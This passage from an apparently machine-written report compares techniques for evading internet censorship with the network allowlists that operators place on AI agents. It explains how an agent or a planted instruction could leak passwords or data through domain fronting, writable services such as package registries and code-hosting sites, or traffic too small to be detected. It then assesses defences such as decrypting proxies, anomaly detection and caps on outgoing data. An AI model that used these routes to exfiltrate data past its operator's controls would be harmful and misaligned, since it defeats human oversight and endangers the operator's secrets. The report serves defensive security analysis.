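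The figure of 22 in 30, or 73%, counts companies rather than websites. CloudFront alone served 63% of the site names in the sample, and fronting failed there, so the share of the web available as cover may have been much lower. But smaller providers served popular sites too. Of the 38 CDNs, 26 served at least one site from a domain among the 10,000 most popular.

Some results rest on limited evidence. The team tested at most 25 sites on each CDN. On a few CDNs they tested five or fewer, which isn't enough to establish that a CDN blocked fronting everywhere. They also inferred, without opening accounts, that a new customer could receive fronted traffic as existing sites did. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how long a provider would tolerate such a customer.

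Providers have kept tightening their rules. Microsoft's final deadline came after the test, and the security newsletter Risky Business reported that another large CDN had begun telling customers in late October 2023 that it would end support. The count of 22 therefore reflects 2023 and is probably too high for today.

### Encrypted server names

Evaders needed fronting because TLS sent the site's name unencrypted. If programs could encrypt that name, they wouldn't have to use another site's name instead. In an essay shared in *US congress wrote a letter to Google and Amazon on domain fronting* (Muffett, 2018), the security engineer Alec Muffett proposed that developers quietly give up fronting and work on encrypted server names.

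The current design, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), splits the opening message of a connection in two. The outer part carries a generic name belonging to the CDN, and the inner part carries the real site's name. The program encrypts the inner part with a key it usually gets through DNS. A filter on the path can see that someone is visiting one of the CDN's customers, but not which one. ECH also avoids Amazon's complaint about masquerading, because the CDN offers it deliberately and no unrelated customer's name appears.

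Censors responded by blocking the encryption itself. In late July 2020, China's firewall began dropping connections that used ESNI, an earlier version of the design, as researchers from iYouPort, the University of Maryland and the Great Firewall Report documented that August. Few sites depended on ESNI at the time, so the block did China little harm. In November 2024, weeks after a large CDN had switched on ECH for many of its customers, Russia blocked connections that combined ECH with that CDN's generic name, and an agency under Roskomnadzor advised site owners to turn ECH off.

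A new privacy feature gives strong cover only once so much ordinary traffic uses it that blocking it would cause more disruption than a censor will accept, and both states acted before that point. Browser developers have tried to get around this by having browsers send a dummy ECH field even when they have no key, so that the field's presence doesn't show whether ECH is really in use.

ECH makes less difference to an egress proxy than to a national filter. The program still has to tell the proxy which host it wants before the encrypted connection begins, and ECH doesn't hide that request. But the proxy can no longer check that the name in the opening message matches the name in the request. An operator can usually restore this check by disabling ECH on the agent's machine or refusing connections that use it, since most software also works without it. Losing ECH would matter little on a machine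 that runs one agent, though it might be unacceptable for a whole country.

### Where this leaves an agent's proxy

Claude Code's built-in proxy has the same weakness as the filters that meek and Signal got past. By default, it trusts the hostname that a program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic to check it. Anthropic warns that sandboxed code could use domain fronting to get past the allowlist, but doesn't cite a case in which an agent or a malicious package has done so.

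Exploiting this would require an allowlisted site on a CDN that still tolerates mismatched names, and a useful destination on the same CDN. An outside attacker can set up the destination in advance by becoming a customer of the CDN, as the circumvention projects did. An agent acting alone would have to use sites that are already there. Longer allowlists carry more of this risk, because each entry on a shared CDN makes the operator depend on that provider's policy. Providers that began checking names also protected operators, but operators can't control whether those checks continue.

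An operator who needs what Anthropic calls "stronger guarantees" should run a custom proxy that decrypts traffic, and install its certificate inside the sandbox. The proxy can then read the inner name and refuse requests that don't match. MITRE lists TLS inspection as its only mitigation for domain fronting.

Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its built-in proxy decrypt traffic, but the setting is meant for inserting real passwords where the agent sees only placeholders, and according to Anthropic it adds no content filtering. An operator who installs a custom proxy to close the fronting gap must rebuild Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check there, because Claude Code doesn't apply them to traffic that goes through a custom proxy. If the operator instead sends the traffic onward through a company's existing proxy, Claude Code still applies its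 allowlist first, but it skips the local-address check because the company's proxy looks up the address. That proxy would then have to refuse local addresses, as well as decrypt the traffic and compare the names.

Some programs accept only one particular certificate, a practice called certificate pinning. Fifield and colleagues recommended it to protect users from a censor who could issue false certificates. Pinned connections fail behind an operator's inspecting proxy, which is safe but inconvenient. Administrators often respond by exempting the affected site from decryption, so the proxy must again rely on the announced name for that site.

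## What happened when evaders used permitted services and user-writable platforms?

A proxy that decrypts requests can catch domain fronting, because the hostname in the TLS handshake doesn't match the one inside the request. This check doesn't catch someone who leaves data on a permitted site for somebody else to collect, because the request goes where it appears to go and the site handles it like any other user's.

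### What a list entry admits

An allowlist entry names a service, so it admits everything the service lets its users do. If an operator lists a code-hosting site so that an agent can download a library, anyone with an account can also start a project, post a comment or upload a file there. A filter that checks only the host name can't distinguish these uses from a download. The entry also lets the agent reach whatever other users, including attackers, have put on the site.

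*What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from the security company PromptArmor, describes several common entries with this problem. Developers add npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, so that agents can install software. But anyone with a free account can also publish packages there, so a planted instruction could make an agent publish confidential data in a package. An attacker can also use a page on a permitted site to send further instructions to an agent that is already following the first ones.

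Circumvention researchers had seen the value of such sites by 2010. In *Chipping Away at Censorship Firewalls with User-Generated Content*, Burnett, Feamster and Vempala pointed out that many websites already let people upload photos, comments and videos to computers they don't own. If evaders used those sites, nobody abroad would have to run a relay.

### Four research systems

Collage, a system by Burnett and colleagues, hid pieces of a message in ordinary-looking photos or posts on sites such as Flickr and Twitter. The receiver's software visited those sites much as a normal user would and rebuilt the message from the pieces it found. Senders could publish spare pieces, so the receiver might still recover the message even if the censor blocked 90% of the pieces.

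This used a lot of space, because the tools of the time could hide data equal to only 1% to 5% of a photo's size. A 23-kilobyte summary of one day's news needed nine photos and took about a minute to retrieve over a fast connection. A 194-byte message needed three tweets and took five seconds. At the rate of the news summary, a 10-megabyte customer database would need almost 4,000 photos, though a password would easily fit in one.

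Collage had to hide its messages because the censor could view the same public pages as everyone else. An agent may not need to disguise the files it uploads if its operator doesn't decrypt uploads, because the proxy can't read them anyway. We therefore can't use Collage's low capacity to estimate how much an agent could send through a user-writable platform.

Email offered another route, on the assumption that no censor would block all of it. *SWEET* (2012) carried web traffic in messages between a user's ordinary email account and a server abroad. In tests with the ten most visited websites, the first content typically appeared after about five seconds. The need to avoid standing out limited use more than this delay did. *SWEET* estimated that a cautious user could load 35 to 70 pages a day while keeping the number of emails within the normal range.

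*CloudTransport* (Brubaker, Houmansadr and Shmatikov, 2014) passed traffic through a cloud storage account. The user's software uploaded requests as files, a relay abroad downloaded them, and replies came back the same way. The user never connected to the relay directly, so a censor gained little by discovering its address. Blocking the storage service would also have cut off every business that used it.

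CloudTransport loaded web pages about as fast as Tor with a common disguise, and most uploads were faster. A five-minute video played without interruption after an initial wait. But the team tested only one user and one relay, and left a realistic large-scale trial for later. Users also had to pay for the storage account. On Amazon, the cheaper of the two versions could cost them up to $0.34 a day even when they weren't browsing.

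Video calls eventually offered the most capacity of these covers. *Poking a Hole in the Wall* (Barradas, Santos and colleagues, 2020) described Protozoa, which carried other internet traffic inside an encrypted video call. It reached about 1.4 megabits per second, about 200 times the maximum of an earlier system of the same kind. The team used it to open blocked sites from China, Russia and India. Each user needed a trusted person outside the country to take the call and forward the traffic.

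### Why few of these systems reached the public

In August 2010, Collage's co-author Nick Feamster wrote in a post quoted by Index on Censorship that "time will tell" whether people would adopt the tool widely. There is little sign that they did, and this outcome was common. *A review of internet censorship* (Grübl, Enguix and Stiller, 2026) examined 70 circumvention studies from roughly the previous decade. It concluded that many of the proposed tools were niche or theoretical, and that researchers rarely tested them against real censors.

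For *Bridging Barriers*, Xue, Ablove and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people about this gap, from 12 organisations that run circumvention services and together serve more than 100 million users a month. They found that academic researchers often value new ideas over making existing tools easier to use, and that designs based on voice chat or online games seldom become tools that people can install. One provider compared working from outside a censored country to "trying to solve a problem you don't experience or understand".

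The providers worked hard to make their tools simple, for example by letting users connect with a single button. The research systems required much more of their users. People using Collage needed special software and had to agree in advance on where to look for messages. CloudTransport required a storage account with a foreign company, which revealed the user's identity to that company and to whoever processed the payment. Protozoa worked only for people who knew someone abroad.

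MailMyWeb, a cruder commercial service that the SWEET paper describes, fetched web pages on request and emailed them to customers. It worked poorly with interactive sites, and customers who wanted a page behind a login had to email the company their password.

Researchers later used user-writable services for a narrower purpose, which was to give people the address of a fast relay. This takes only a short exchange of messages. *Ten Years Gone* (Vines, 2024) redesigned CloudTransport for this purpose because its running costs and paid accounts had been serious drawbacks. The new version needed to carry only about a kilobyte per message, could take up to a minute to deliver each one, and required no account from the user. Other researchers built a similar channel on Amazon's message queue service, which programs use to pass messages to each other. According to Grübl and colleagues, this channel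 became part of Snowflake and Tor Browser, so it did reach ordinary users.

Most of the obstacles that kept the public from using these systems would matter less to an agent, which doesn't need a simple interface and can tolerate long delays. A message too small for web browsing can still hold a password or an access key. Low adoption is therefore weak evidence about whether the methods would work for exfiltration. It does mean that few of them have faced a defender who was seriously trying to stop them.

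### GitHub and China

GitHub became the standard example of a platform too useful to block after China briefly blocked it in 2013. Users in China lost access on 21 January, and the government gave no public reason. Kai-Fu Lee, who had once run Google's business in China, protested on Weibo that the block would cut Chinese programmers off from the rest of the world and make them less competitive. Access returned within about two days, though the protest may not have caused this.

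GitHub encrypted all its traffic, so China's censors couldn't tell which project someone was reading and couldn't easily block only the pages they disliked. The anti-censorship group GreatFire took advantage of this by using two GitHub projects to give people in China access to blocked material, including the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. Others placed copies of censored sites on Amazon's cloud. Brubaker and colleagues cite a report that China left Amazon alone because blocking it would have disrupted "thousands of services in China".

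In March 2015, attackers targeted the host instead. A flood of traffic had already run up GreatFire's hosting bill, and on 26 March a similar flood hit its two GitHub projects. The second attack lasted about five days, and GitHub called it the largest in its history.

Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, traced the flood to equipment alongside China's national firewall and named this equipment the Great Cannon. It altered some of the traffic heading for servers of the Chinese search company Baidu, which made the browsers of unsuspecting visitors to other websites send requests to GitHub. GitHub believed the attackers wanted to force it to remove certain content. The site had intermittent outages but kept hosting the projects.

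Wendzel and colleagues distinguish between removing content at its source and preventing people from reaching it. The attack on GitHub was apparently an attempt to force removal by a state unwilling to accept the consequences of blocking the site. GitHub stayed available in China because it was too useful to block, but this also made the company a target. Amazon and Google faced milder pressure of the same kind over domain fronting, and they gave in.

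Popularity alone didn't protect a platform from blocking. Burnett and colleagues found parts of Flickr blocked in China in January 2010, and China had also filtered Facebook and Twitter, despite their enormous audiences elsewhere. Chinese companies offered substitutes for social networks and photo sites, but programmers had no real substitute for GitHub because it hosted the software they depended on.

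An agent's operator may depend on GitHub for the same reason, but usually needs only part of it. For example, an agent that installs libraries has to read certain projects but may never need to publish anything. China could not allow reading on GitHub while blocking publishing, but an operator who decrypts the agent's traffic can. An operator who copies the libraries to a read-only mirror may not need GitHub on the allowlist at all.

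### How malware uses the same services

Criminals and spies have used permitted services for years, so the risk doesn't depend on an agent inventing a new technique. In 2015, the security company FireEye described Hammertoss, malware made by APT29, the Russian state group that also used meek. The malware checked Twitter for instructions, collected more commands hidden in pictures on sites such as GitHub, and uploaded stolen files to cloud storage.

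This resembles Collage, but APT29 had a much easier task because it controlled the software at both ends and had only a few victims to manage.

Two studies from 2023 suggest how common the practice had become. Yao, Fuller and colleagues, in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, analysed 10,000 malware samples and found 893 that abused ordinary web applications. These came from 97 malware families and used 29 services. The security company Recorded Future looked at more than 400 families and found that about a quarter abused legitimate internet services. Over two-thirds of those used more than one.

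The 9% and 25% figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts samples and the other counts families. A family can include thousands of nearly identical samples or only a few. Both figures may also be too low, because analysts can study only the malware they have caught, and attackers use these services partly to avoid being caught. Still, even the lower figure shows that the method is routine. Because one family can use several services, removing a single service from an allowlist may not stop it.

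Providers can delete the accounts and files involved, but there is less evidence on how quickly they do. Yao and colleagues found that slow cooperation between investigators and providers let this kind of malware thrive. By the time they published, their work with providers had led to the removal of only half of the malicious content they had found and reported.

How quickly a provider removes content matters most when the malware needs the service repeatedly. If the provider deletes the page where malware looks for its instructions, the attacker may lose control of infected machines. Deleting a stolen file doesn't help once the attacker has downloaded it. An operator therefore can't count on a provider's abuse team to prevent exfiltration, though the provider's records may help establish what the attacker took.

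### Four properties of a risky list entry

An operator can judge the risk of an allowlist entry better from four properties of the service than from the reputation of the company behind it, because GitHub, Amazon and Google are all reputable.

The first is whether the agent can write to it. Publishing a package, posting a comment and submitting a form all count. Blocking uploads doesn't always prevent writing. PromptArmor describes an online form that accepts a submission through an ordinary page request. Keeping the operator's own passwords away from the agent isn't enough either, because an attacker can include the key to their own account in the planted instructions, and the agent then writes to that account.

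It also matters whether outsiders can read what the agent writes. A private error-reporting service may receive confidential data that only the operator's staff and the provider can see, while anyone can read what the agent posts publicly on a code-hosting site. An attacker can also obtain data that never appears on a public page. Some services give each customer a separate web address and a record of the requests it receives, so an attacker who has such an address can see what an agent sent to it.

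An operator can allowlist its own part of a service without admitting everyone else's if the service gives each customer a distinct host name, as some cloud providers do. PromptArmor advises listing that exact name, which avoids the wildcard problem that Cursor warns about. If all customers share one host name, the allowlist can't separate them, and the operator needs a proxy that can read the request or a restriction that the provider enforces.

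Finally, a service may fetch other addresses on request, which creates a transitive path. MailMyWeb let customers reach a blocked page by contacting only their email provider. Grübl and colleagues described a later system that used news-feed aggregators, which collect updates from other sites for their subscribers. Its designers tested it against real censorship and reported speeds of up to 4.86 megabits per second. Translation sites and web archives can also visit an address that a user supplies.

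The table applies these questions to some typical entries. Individual providers differ, and their settings can change the answers.

| Entry on the list | Can the agent write? | Can outsiders read what it writes? | Does the entry separate accounts? | Does the service fetch other addresses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static documentation site | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| Public package registry | Yes, with any account | Yes | No | Not usually |
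| Public code-hosting site | Yes, with any account | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Operator's own cloud storage, listed by exact host name | Yes, if it has permission | Only if the operator allows it | Yes | Not usually |
| Wildcard covering a cloud provider's customers | Yes | Yes, in an attacker's account | No | Yes, if it covers rented servers |
| Translation site or web archive | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes |

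The properties matter most in combination. A service that the agent can write to is fairly safe if outsiders can't read what it writes and the agent can't reach anyone else's account. A public website that accepts no input and fetches nothing is safer still, although its owner can see the requests it receives. A service that fetches any address on request can undermine the whole allowlist by itself, because the agent can give it the address of an attacker's server.

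These answers assume that a service works as its owner intended. Agents in OpenAI's evaluations misused a permitted package mirror through software flaws and shared credentials. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that limiting which destinations agents can reach could not prevent this on its own.

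## How well did inspecting the traffic work?

When a censor couldn't block a destination outright, it could try to recognise forbidden traffic by its form. Even in encrypted traffic, a filter can see the size and timing of the packets (the small units in which networks carry data), how the connection opens, and how each end reacts when something goes wrong. Researchers found such telltale signs in most of the evasion tools they examined. Whether a censor could use those signs depended largely on how often innocent traffic shared them.

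Two figures therefore matter for any test: its detection rate (the share of evading connections it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of innocent connections it flags).

### Imitations and the details they missed

Several tools from around 2012 disguised their traffic as something a censor would hesitate to block, such as a Skype call. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) compared three of these tools with the programs they imitated.

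Two of them, SkypeMorph and StegoTorus, copied the sizes and timing of Skype's packets because their designers expected censors to analyse traffic statistically. Both passed that test but lacked much more obvious features of Skype traffic. For example, a genuine Skype call keeps a second connection open beside the one that carries sound and video, and neither tool had one. Out of seven groups of simple checks that anyone in control of a single Wi-Fi router could have run, SkypeMorph failed four and StegoTorus failed six.

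Adding the missing parts wouldn't have solved the problem. Houmansadr and colleagues considered hypothetical improved versions with a dummy second connection and showed that a censor could expose them by dropping a few packets from the call. Genuine Skype responds with a burst of activity on the second connection, but the dummy connection doesn't change. To be convincing, an imitation would have to copy every part of the original program, its reaction to every error, and even the bugs of one particular version. A censor needs to find only a few mismatches. The team concluded that tools should run the genuine program and carry their data inside it.

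Operators have the same advantage if their agents use only a few known programs. A malicious script disguised as a package installer has to match the real installer in every respect that the proxy checks.

### Genuine programs carrying the wrong contents

*Cover Your ACKs* (Geddes, Schuchard and Hopper, 2013) showed that even a perfect disguise could fail, because hidden traffic and its cover have different network requirements. A voice call can lose some packets with little effect on the sound, but a download needs all of them. In the laboratory, dropping a handful of packets and duplicating others at a rate of 5% stalled a SkypeMorph transfer indefinitely. This did not affect the quality of voice calls, so a censor could do it to every call without working out which ones were fake.

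Researchers found two other kinds of mismatch, one in who talks to whom and one in the contents of the traffic. FreeWave, a tool that sent data through real Skype calls, relied on other users' computers to relay the calls and hide its server. But Skype tries to connect callers directly first, which revealed the server's address. FreeWave also turned data into modem-like sounds, which Skype encoded into packets of much more uniform length than it produced for human speech.

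Sun and Shmatikov (2024) extended this approach in *Differential Degradation Vulnerabilities in Censorship Circumvention Systems* to newer tools, including Snowflake and Protozoa, that hide inside the channels of real video-call software. A censor can worsen network conditions in ways that harm the hidden traffic much more than the cover traffic.

Degrading the network would do less to stop an agent from leaking a password, which takes only one short message.

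### Measuring the false alarms

Houmansadr and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would flag innocent traffic. Wang, Dyer and colleagues measured this in *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation* (2015), using about 14 million connections recorded on a university campus.

One of the 2013 tests did very badly. StegoTorus hid data in fake PDF files that lacked a valid internal index, so the proposed test checked each PDF's index. But about 43% of the nearly 11,000 PDFs in the campus traffic also failed a similar check. Genuine PDFs can fail because browsers often fetch large files in pieces and some software writes faulty PDFs.

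Wang and colleagues then developed tests for five disguises that Tor users could choose at the time. The table shows the best results. Its first row combines two versions of the random-looking disguise.

| Disguise | Telltale sign | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-looking data | A first message with no readable header | 100% | 0.2% |
| Imitated web requests | Random-looking web addresses, all of one length | 100% | 0.003% |
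| Domain fronting through Amazon (meek) | Packet sizes and randomness early in the connection | 98% | 0.02% |
| Domain fronting through Google (meek) | The same | 98% | 0.006% |

The first row shows the weakness of making traffic resemble no known protocol. Most encrypted protocols begin with some unencrypted text, so a connection that is random from its first byte stands out.

The tests for meek took little computing power. They were decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, produced by a machine-learning program, and each tree needed 6 to 13 comparisons per connection. But the trees worked well only on the kind of computer and network the team had trained them on. Under those conditions, detection averaged 99% across all five disguises, with false alarms at 0.2%. When the team changed both the operating system and the network, detection fell as low as 52%, and in one case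 false alarms reached 12%.

Wang and colleagues also warned that the tools' developers could defeat nearly all of these tests with simple updates. The results therefore apply to particular versions of the tools in 2015, and a censor would have had to keep revising its tests as the tools changed.

### Contacting the suspected server

A censor can test a suspected server by active probing, which means connecting to it and seeing how it responds. If the server answers as a Tor relay would, the censor blocks its address. By 2011, China could find a new Tor bridge in under ten minutes this way. After someone in China first connected to a bridge, several computers at different Chinese addresses would probe it.

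Probing makes a fairly inaccurate first test usable. Wendzel and colleagues describe this as multi-stage censoring, in which a quick check of all traffic selects a few connections for closer study. Wang and colleagues estimated from their campus recordings that their tests would have flagged fewer than one connection per second for probing on average, and never more than 54. They expected the false-alarm rate after probing to be essentially zero.

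They also directly measured the accuracy of one kind of probe, which sends a web server a series of normal and odd requests and compares its responses with those of a StegoTorus server. Of 9,320 popular websites, three returned matching responses, a false-alarm rate of 0.03%.

Tool developers responded by hiding their servers' purpose from strangers. Wu, Sippe and colleagues report in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023) that these changes kept Shadowsocks, a popular Chinese circumvention tool, and two related tools unblocked from September 2020 until November 2021.

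Active probing is of little use to an operator with an allowlist. The proxy already refuses unknown servers, and probing a permitted code-hosting site would only confirm what kind of site it is. The operator has a better second check because it controls the machine that sent the traffic. It can find out which program opened the connection, which files that program had read, and what the agent was trying to do at the time.

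### Data hidden in video

Tools that carried data inside real video calls or live streams seemed to address the criticisms made in 2013, and their designers reported good results in tests against statistical detection. *Effective Detection of Multimedia Protocol Tunneling using Machine Learning* (Barradas, Santos and Rodrigues, 2018) retested three such tools with stronger detection methods.

Researchers recorded 1,000 ordinary Skype calls and 1,000 calls at each of three settings of Facet, which plays a banned video inside a Skype call. At the setting that gave the hidden video the most space, the best earlier method caught 90% of Facet calls but wrongly flagged 45% of ordinary ones. A method that combines many decision trees also caught 90% but wrongly flagged only 2%. For DeltaShaper, which carries general internet traffic, catching 90% still came with a false alarm rate of 14% to 18%,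 depending on the test. The third tool, CovertCast, was easy to detect even with an earlier method.

These results depended on having labelled examples of both kinds of traffic. The team also tried three methods that had no labelled examples of evasion and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The highest score was 0.71, even after the team searched for the best settings, and most were below 0.65. The methods with labelled examples scored 0.99 for Facet and 0.95 for DeltaShaper.

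This is a warning for operators who plan to record an agent's normal traffic and investigate anything unusual. They rarely have examples of real evasion to train a detector on. They could create some by attacking their own systems, but the detector might then miss methods they hadn't tried. An agent's traffic may be more regular than video calls, which would make unusual connections easier to spot, but Barradas and colleagues tested only video.

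Two years later, Protozoa reversed the result. It replaced the contents of a video call while keeping the sizes and timing of its packets, and the same kind of detector scored only 0.59. According to Lantern's summary, a censor would have had to flag about 60% of ordinary calls to catch 80% of Protozoa calls. Few censors could accept that many false alarms, though they could still try the degradation that Sun and Shmatikov describe.

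### China's filter for random-looking traffic

The studies discussed so far tested methods a censor might use. In November 2021, China's firewall began blocking connections that were encrypted from the first byte, including Shadowsocks connections, and Wu and colleagues examined that blocking.

The team sent specially made messages between computers in China and the United States and recorded which ones the firewall blocked. They found that it let a connection through if the first message resembled a common protocol, contained enough readable text, or was clearly not random. It blocked all other connections, rather than detecting particular tools. In more than 99% of the tests, it blocked them without waiting for a probe.

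To estimate the collateral damage, the team applied the same rules to 1.7 billion connections at an American university, without blocking anything. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of them, and nearly all of those were probably innocent.

China reduced this damage in two ways. It applied the rules only to certain address ranges, mostly at companies that rent out servers, where people often run relays. About 98% of the 5.5 million foreign addresses tested were unaffected. Within the affected ranges, the firewall also blocked only about 26% of the connections that met its criteria, apparently at random. After blocking a connection, it refused further connections from the same user to the same server for up to three minutes.

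If the censor randomly blocks about a quarter of suspect connections, a user who makes ten still has about a 95% chance of at least one block. An innocent program that makes only one has a 74% chance of getting through. Wu and colleagues suggest that China chose this approach to save computing power and limit false alarms.

Developers began releasing fixes in January 2022, about ten weeks after the blocking started, and the fixes still worked in February 2023. The blocking stopped on 15 March 2023, according to GFW Report's presentation of the same title. That may mean the filter was no longer worth running, but China has never explained the decision.

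More recent research has looked for signs that many evasion tools share. In *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (2024), Xue and colleagues used the fact that visiting an encrypted website through a proxy sets up one encrypted connection inside another. Setting up the inner connection leaves a recognisable pattern of packet sizes, even when the outer disguise is different. They tested this at an internet provider with more than a million users and reported reliable detection with little collateral damage. An agent that tunnelled whole browsing sessions through a permitted service might leave the same pattern, but one that posted a single message there would not.

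A censor can also ban an entire kind of traffic, as China did with encrypted server names, so that it doesn't have to pick out the forbidden connections. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* (Anonymous, Niere and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2025 Iran blocked QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, for all 9,000 site names tested. The ban began shortly before a national shutdown and was still in force afterwards. An operator can often ban QUIC too, since most of an agent's tools work without it.

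### Why most alarms can be false

A false-alarm rate of 0.6% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare evasion is. If N connections include E evasions, and a test has detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the share of its alarms that are correct is:

d × E / (d × E + f × (N − E))

Suppose a test catches 99% of evasions and wrongly flags 0.6% of innocent connections. If 10 of a million connections are evasions, the test raises about 10 correct alarms and 6,000 false ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct. If 10 of 2,000 connections are evasions, the same test raises about 10 correct alarms and only 12 false ones, so about 45% are correct.

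Wang and colleagues give a more extreme example. If one connection in a billion is an evasion, a test that catches 99% of evasions and wrongly flags 1% of other connections will be right about once in every ten million alarms. A state that blocked every flagged connection would block almost only innocent users.

The next table shows how the result changes with the size and quality of the task. All the rows assume 99% detection.

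| Situation | Connections | Evasions | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a national network | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.6% | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| One agent | 2,000 | 10 | 0.6% | 12 | 45% |
| One agent that evades once | 2,000 | 1 | 0.6% | 12 | 8% |
| One agent, with a better test | 2,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 1 | 91% |
| A fleet of 1,000 agents | 2,000,000 | 10 | 0.6% | 12,000 | 0.08% |

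### What an agent's workload changes

An operator has several ways to get the better results in the table. It often knows what an agent's job should involve. For example, an agent that is updating a library and running the tests needs the package registry, the code-hosting site and perhaps some documentation. The operator can also run similar jobs under supervision and record which programs contact which hosts, how often, and how much data they send.

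Agents also tend to run in identical environments, copied from one template and connected to the same network. Wang and colleagues' decision trees worked best under those conditions. A national censor, by contrast, has to deal with millions of different phones and computers.

False alarms also do less harm to an operator than to a censor. The operator can pause an agent for a few minutes while someone checks an alarm, and the dozen false alarms in the table would be manageable. A person who had to check 6,000 would soon start dismissing them, much as users do with permission prompts.

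Several things could undo these advantages. A general-purpose agent that browses the web and installs unfamiliar software has no narrow routine to compare its traffic with. Even for a fixed job, a new model or a software update can change the traffic, so earlier recordings may no longer match it. In a large fleet, the false alarms add up until the operator has the same problem as a national censor. Grouping agents by job helps only if it lowers the false-alarm rate, because the total number of connections stays the same.

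The largest uncertainty is the assumed detection rate of 99%. The high rates in these studies came from tunnels, which give a detector plenty to measure because they carry a lot of data for a long time. The test for meek examined the first 30 packets of a connection. The best method for Facet needed 30 seconds of traffic to score 0.99, and with one second it scored 0.81.

An agent that leaks a password in a comment on a permitted site may send only one short request, and to an observer who can't decrypt the traffic, that request may look like any of the agent's legitimate comments. No study described here measured how often such leaks are detected, and the rate could be far below 99%. An operator who decrypts the traffic can read the comment, but then has to judge its content as well as its form.

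### Limits on volume

Some defences don't depend on recognising an evasion. An operator can cap how much data an agent may send out each day, whatever the data contains and wherever it goes. The cap can be tight for many coding jobs, because an agent that installs software receives far more data than it sends.

A large AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can be about one terabyte (a million megabytes). Sending that much under a cap of 10 megabytes a day would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. The cap protects smaller amounts of data much less, and less still if many agents pool their separate allowances.

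| What leaves | Size | One agent | 1,000 agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | Under 1 kilobyte | At once | At once |
| Small customer database | 10 megabytes | 1 day | Under 2 minutes |
| Large collection of source code | 1 gigabyte | 100 days | About 2.4 hours |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 274 years | 100 days |

(The times assume that agents spread their sending evenly over the day.)

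Anthropic uses this method to protect its model weights. In its May 2025 announcement *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that anyone copying them would either need a long time or cause an unusual rise in traffic, which security systems could block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already broken deep into its systems.

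Those systems hold one very large secret, so a strict limit can guard against theft and still allow some normal work. A coding agent's limit is harder to set. If its model runs on another company's servers, the agent regularly sends them code and documents, which could quickly use up 10 megabytes. The operator would need to set a higher limit for that service and a low one for everything else. An agent that publishes software or makes backups would also need a higher limit, at least for the hosts that receive them.

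The limit on outgoing data also has to cover everything that leaves, including the text of web addresses and DNS lookups, and it has to apply to the total across all agents and days. Otherwise, an agent could stay under a daily limit for months without anyone noticing how much it had sent. No practical limit would stop a password from getting out, because a password is smaller than many of the ordinary requests an agent must make.

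## What happened when states themselves switched to allowlists?

Most of the censors discussed so far let traffic through unless they had a reason to block it. Since 2025, Iran and Russia have each spent long periods blocking everything except approved services. These periods are the closest large-scale parallels to an agent's egress allowlist. The switch made ordinary circumvention much harder, but it did so much damage that both governments kept adding exceptions, some of which gave people new ways around the blocks.

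### Iran from June 2025 to May 2026

Iran is unusually well placed to run an allowlist. Most of its international traffic passes through two gateways, and a state company operates the larger one. A domestic network can keep Iranian services working when the gateways close.

In 2019, Iran cut itself off mainly by withdrawing its routes, the announcements that tell other networks how to reach its addresses. In June 2025, during its war with Israel, it left the routes in place and filtered traffic at the national gateway, so the country still looked normally connected to anyone watching only the route announcements. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that the filtering reduced international traffic by about 90%. Domestic services kept running. The government said it wanted to deter Israeli cyberattacks.

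It isn't clear how far the June filter worked as an allowlist. Aceto and colleagues describe a list of permitted protocols rather than permitted sites. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour, 2025) reports tests inside the country in which only name lookups and ordinary web traffic got out. But the paper is short, has a single author, cites some references that look unreliable, and doesn't date the individual tests. Anonymous and colleagues cite Cloudflare data in which web traffic from Iran fell almost to zero on 18 June, so the web can't have stayed generally open throughout.

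Iran's next shutdown was stricter. Protests began on 28 December, and on the evening of 8 January 2026, traffic fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours. About 98% of the country's main address space still had working routes, so the authorities were again filtering at the edge of the network. This time they also cut landlines, the domestic network and the SIM cards of privileged users.

The government could not afford this for long. Iran's communications minister put the loss at about 5 trillion tomans a day, or 90 trillion over 18 days, according to *A Month of Iran's Internet* by Filterwatch, a digital rights project that monitors the country. Online businesses could survive for only about 20 days.

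On 26 January, the government reopened part of the internet through an allowlist. Filterwatch reports that the permitted services included Google and Bing search, Gmail, Outlook, Google Maps, the main app stores, PlayStation, ChatGPT and GitHub. Traffic recovered to only about a quarter of its pre-shutdown level.

Even for this period, the evidence of a true allowlist is indirect. Aceto and colleagues note that NetBlocks, a monitoring group that described the filtering as an allowlist, did not publish the supporting data. Tests by volunteers showed that WhatsApp had stopped working, but a longer blocklist could have caused that too. The low traffic and the short list of foreign services that worked are better evidence.

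Iran cut most people off again on 28 February, as US and Israeli military operations began. Anonymous and colleagues date the end of that shutdown to 25 May. Access now depended heavily on who the user was. For *The price of access*, Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and ordinary users. For the first week or two, fairly open access seemed to be limited to journalists and people with institutional connections. Mobile carriers later sold "Pro Internet" SIM cards to companies and researchers who passed a screening, but the cards reached only a narrow set of services.

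The Tehran Chamber of Commerce had been testing this kind of access since mid-January. Merchants had to show a business card in person, register their device's address and sign a promise not to misuse the connection, which worked only in certain parts of the building.

### What still got through in Iran

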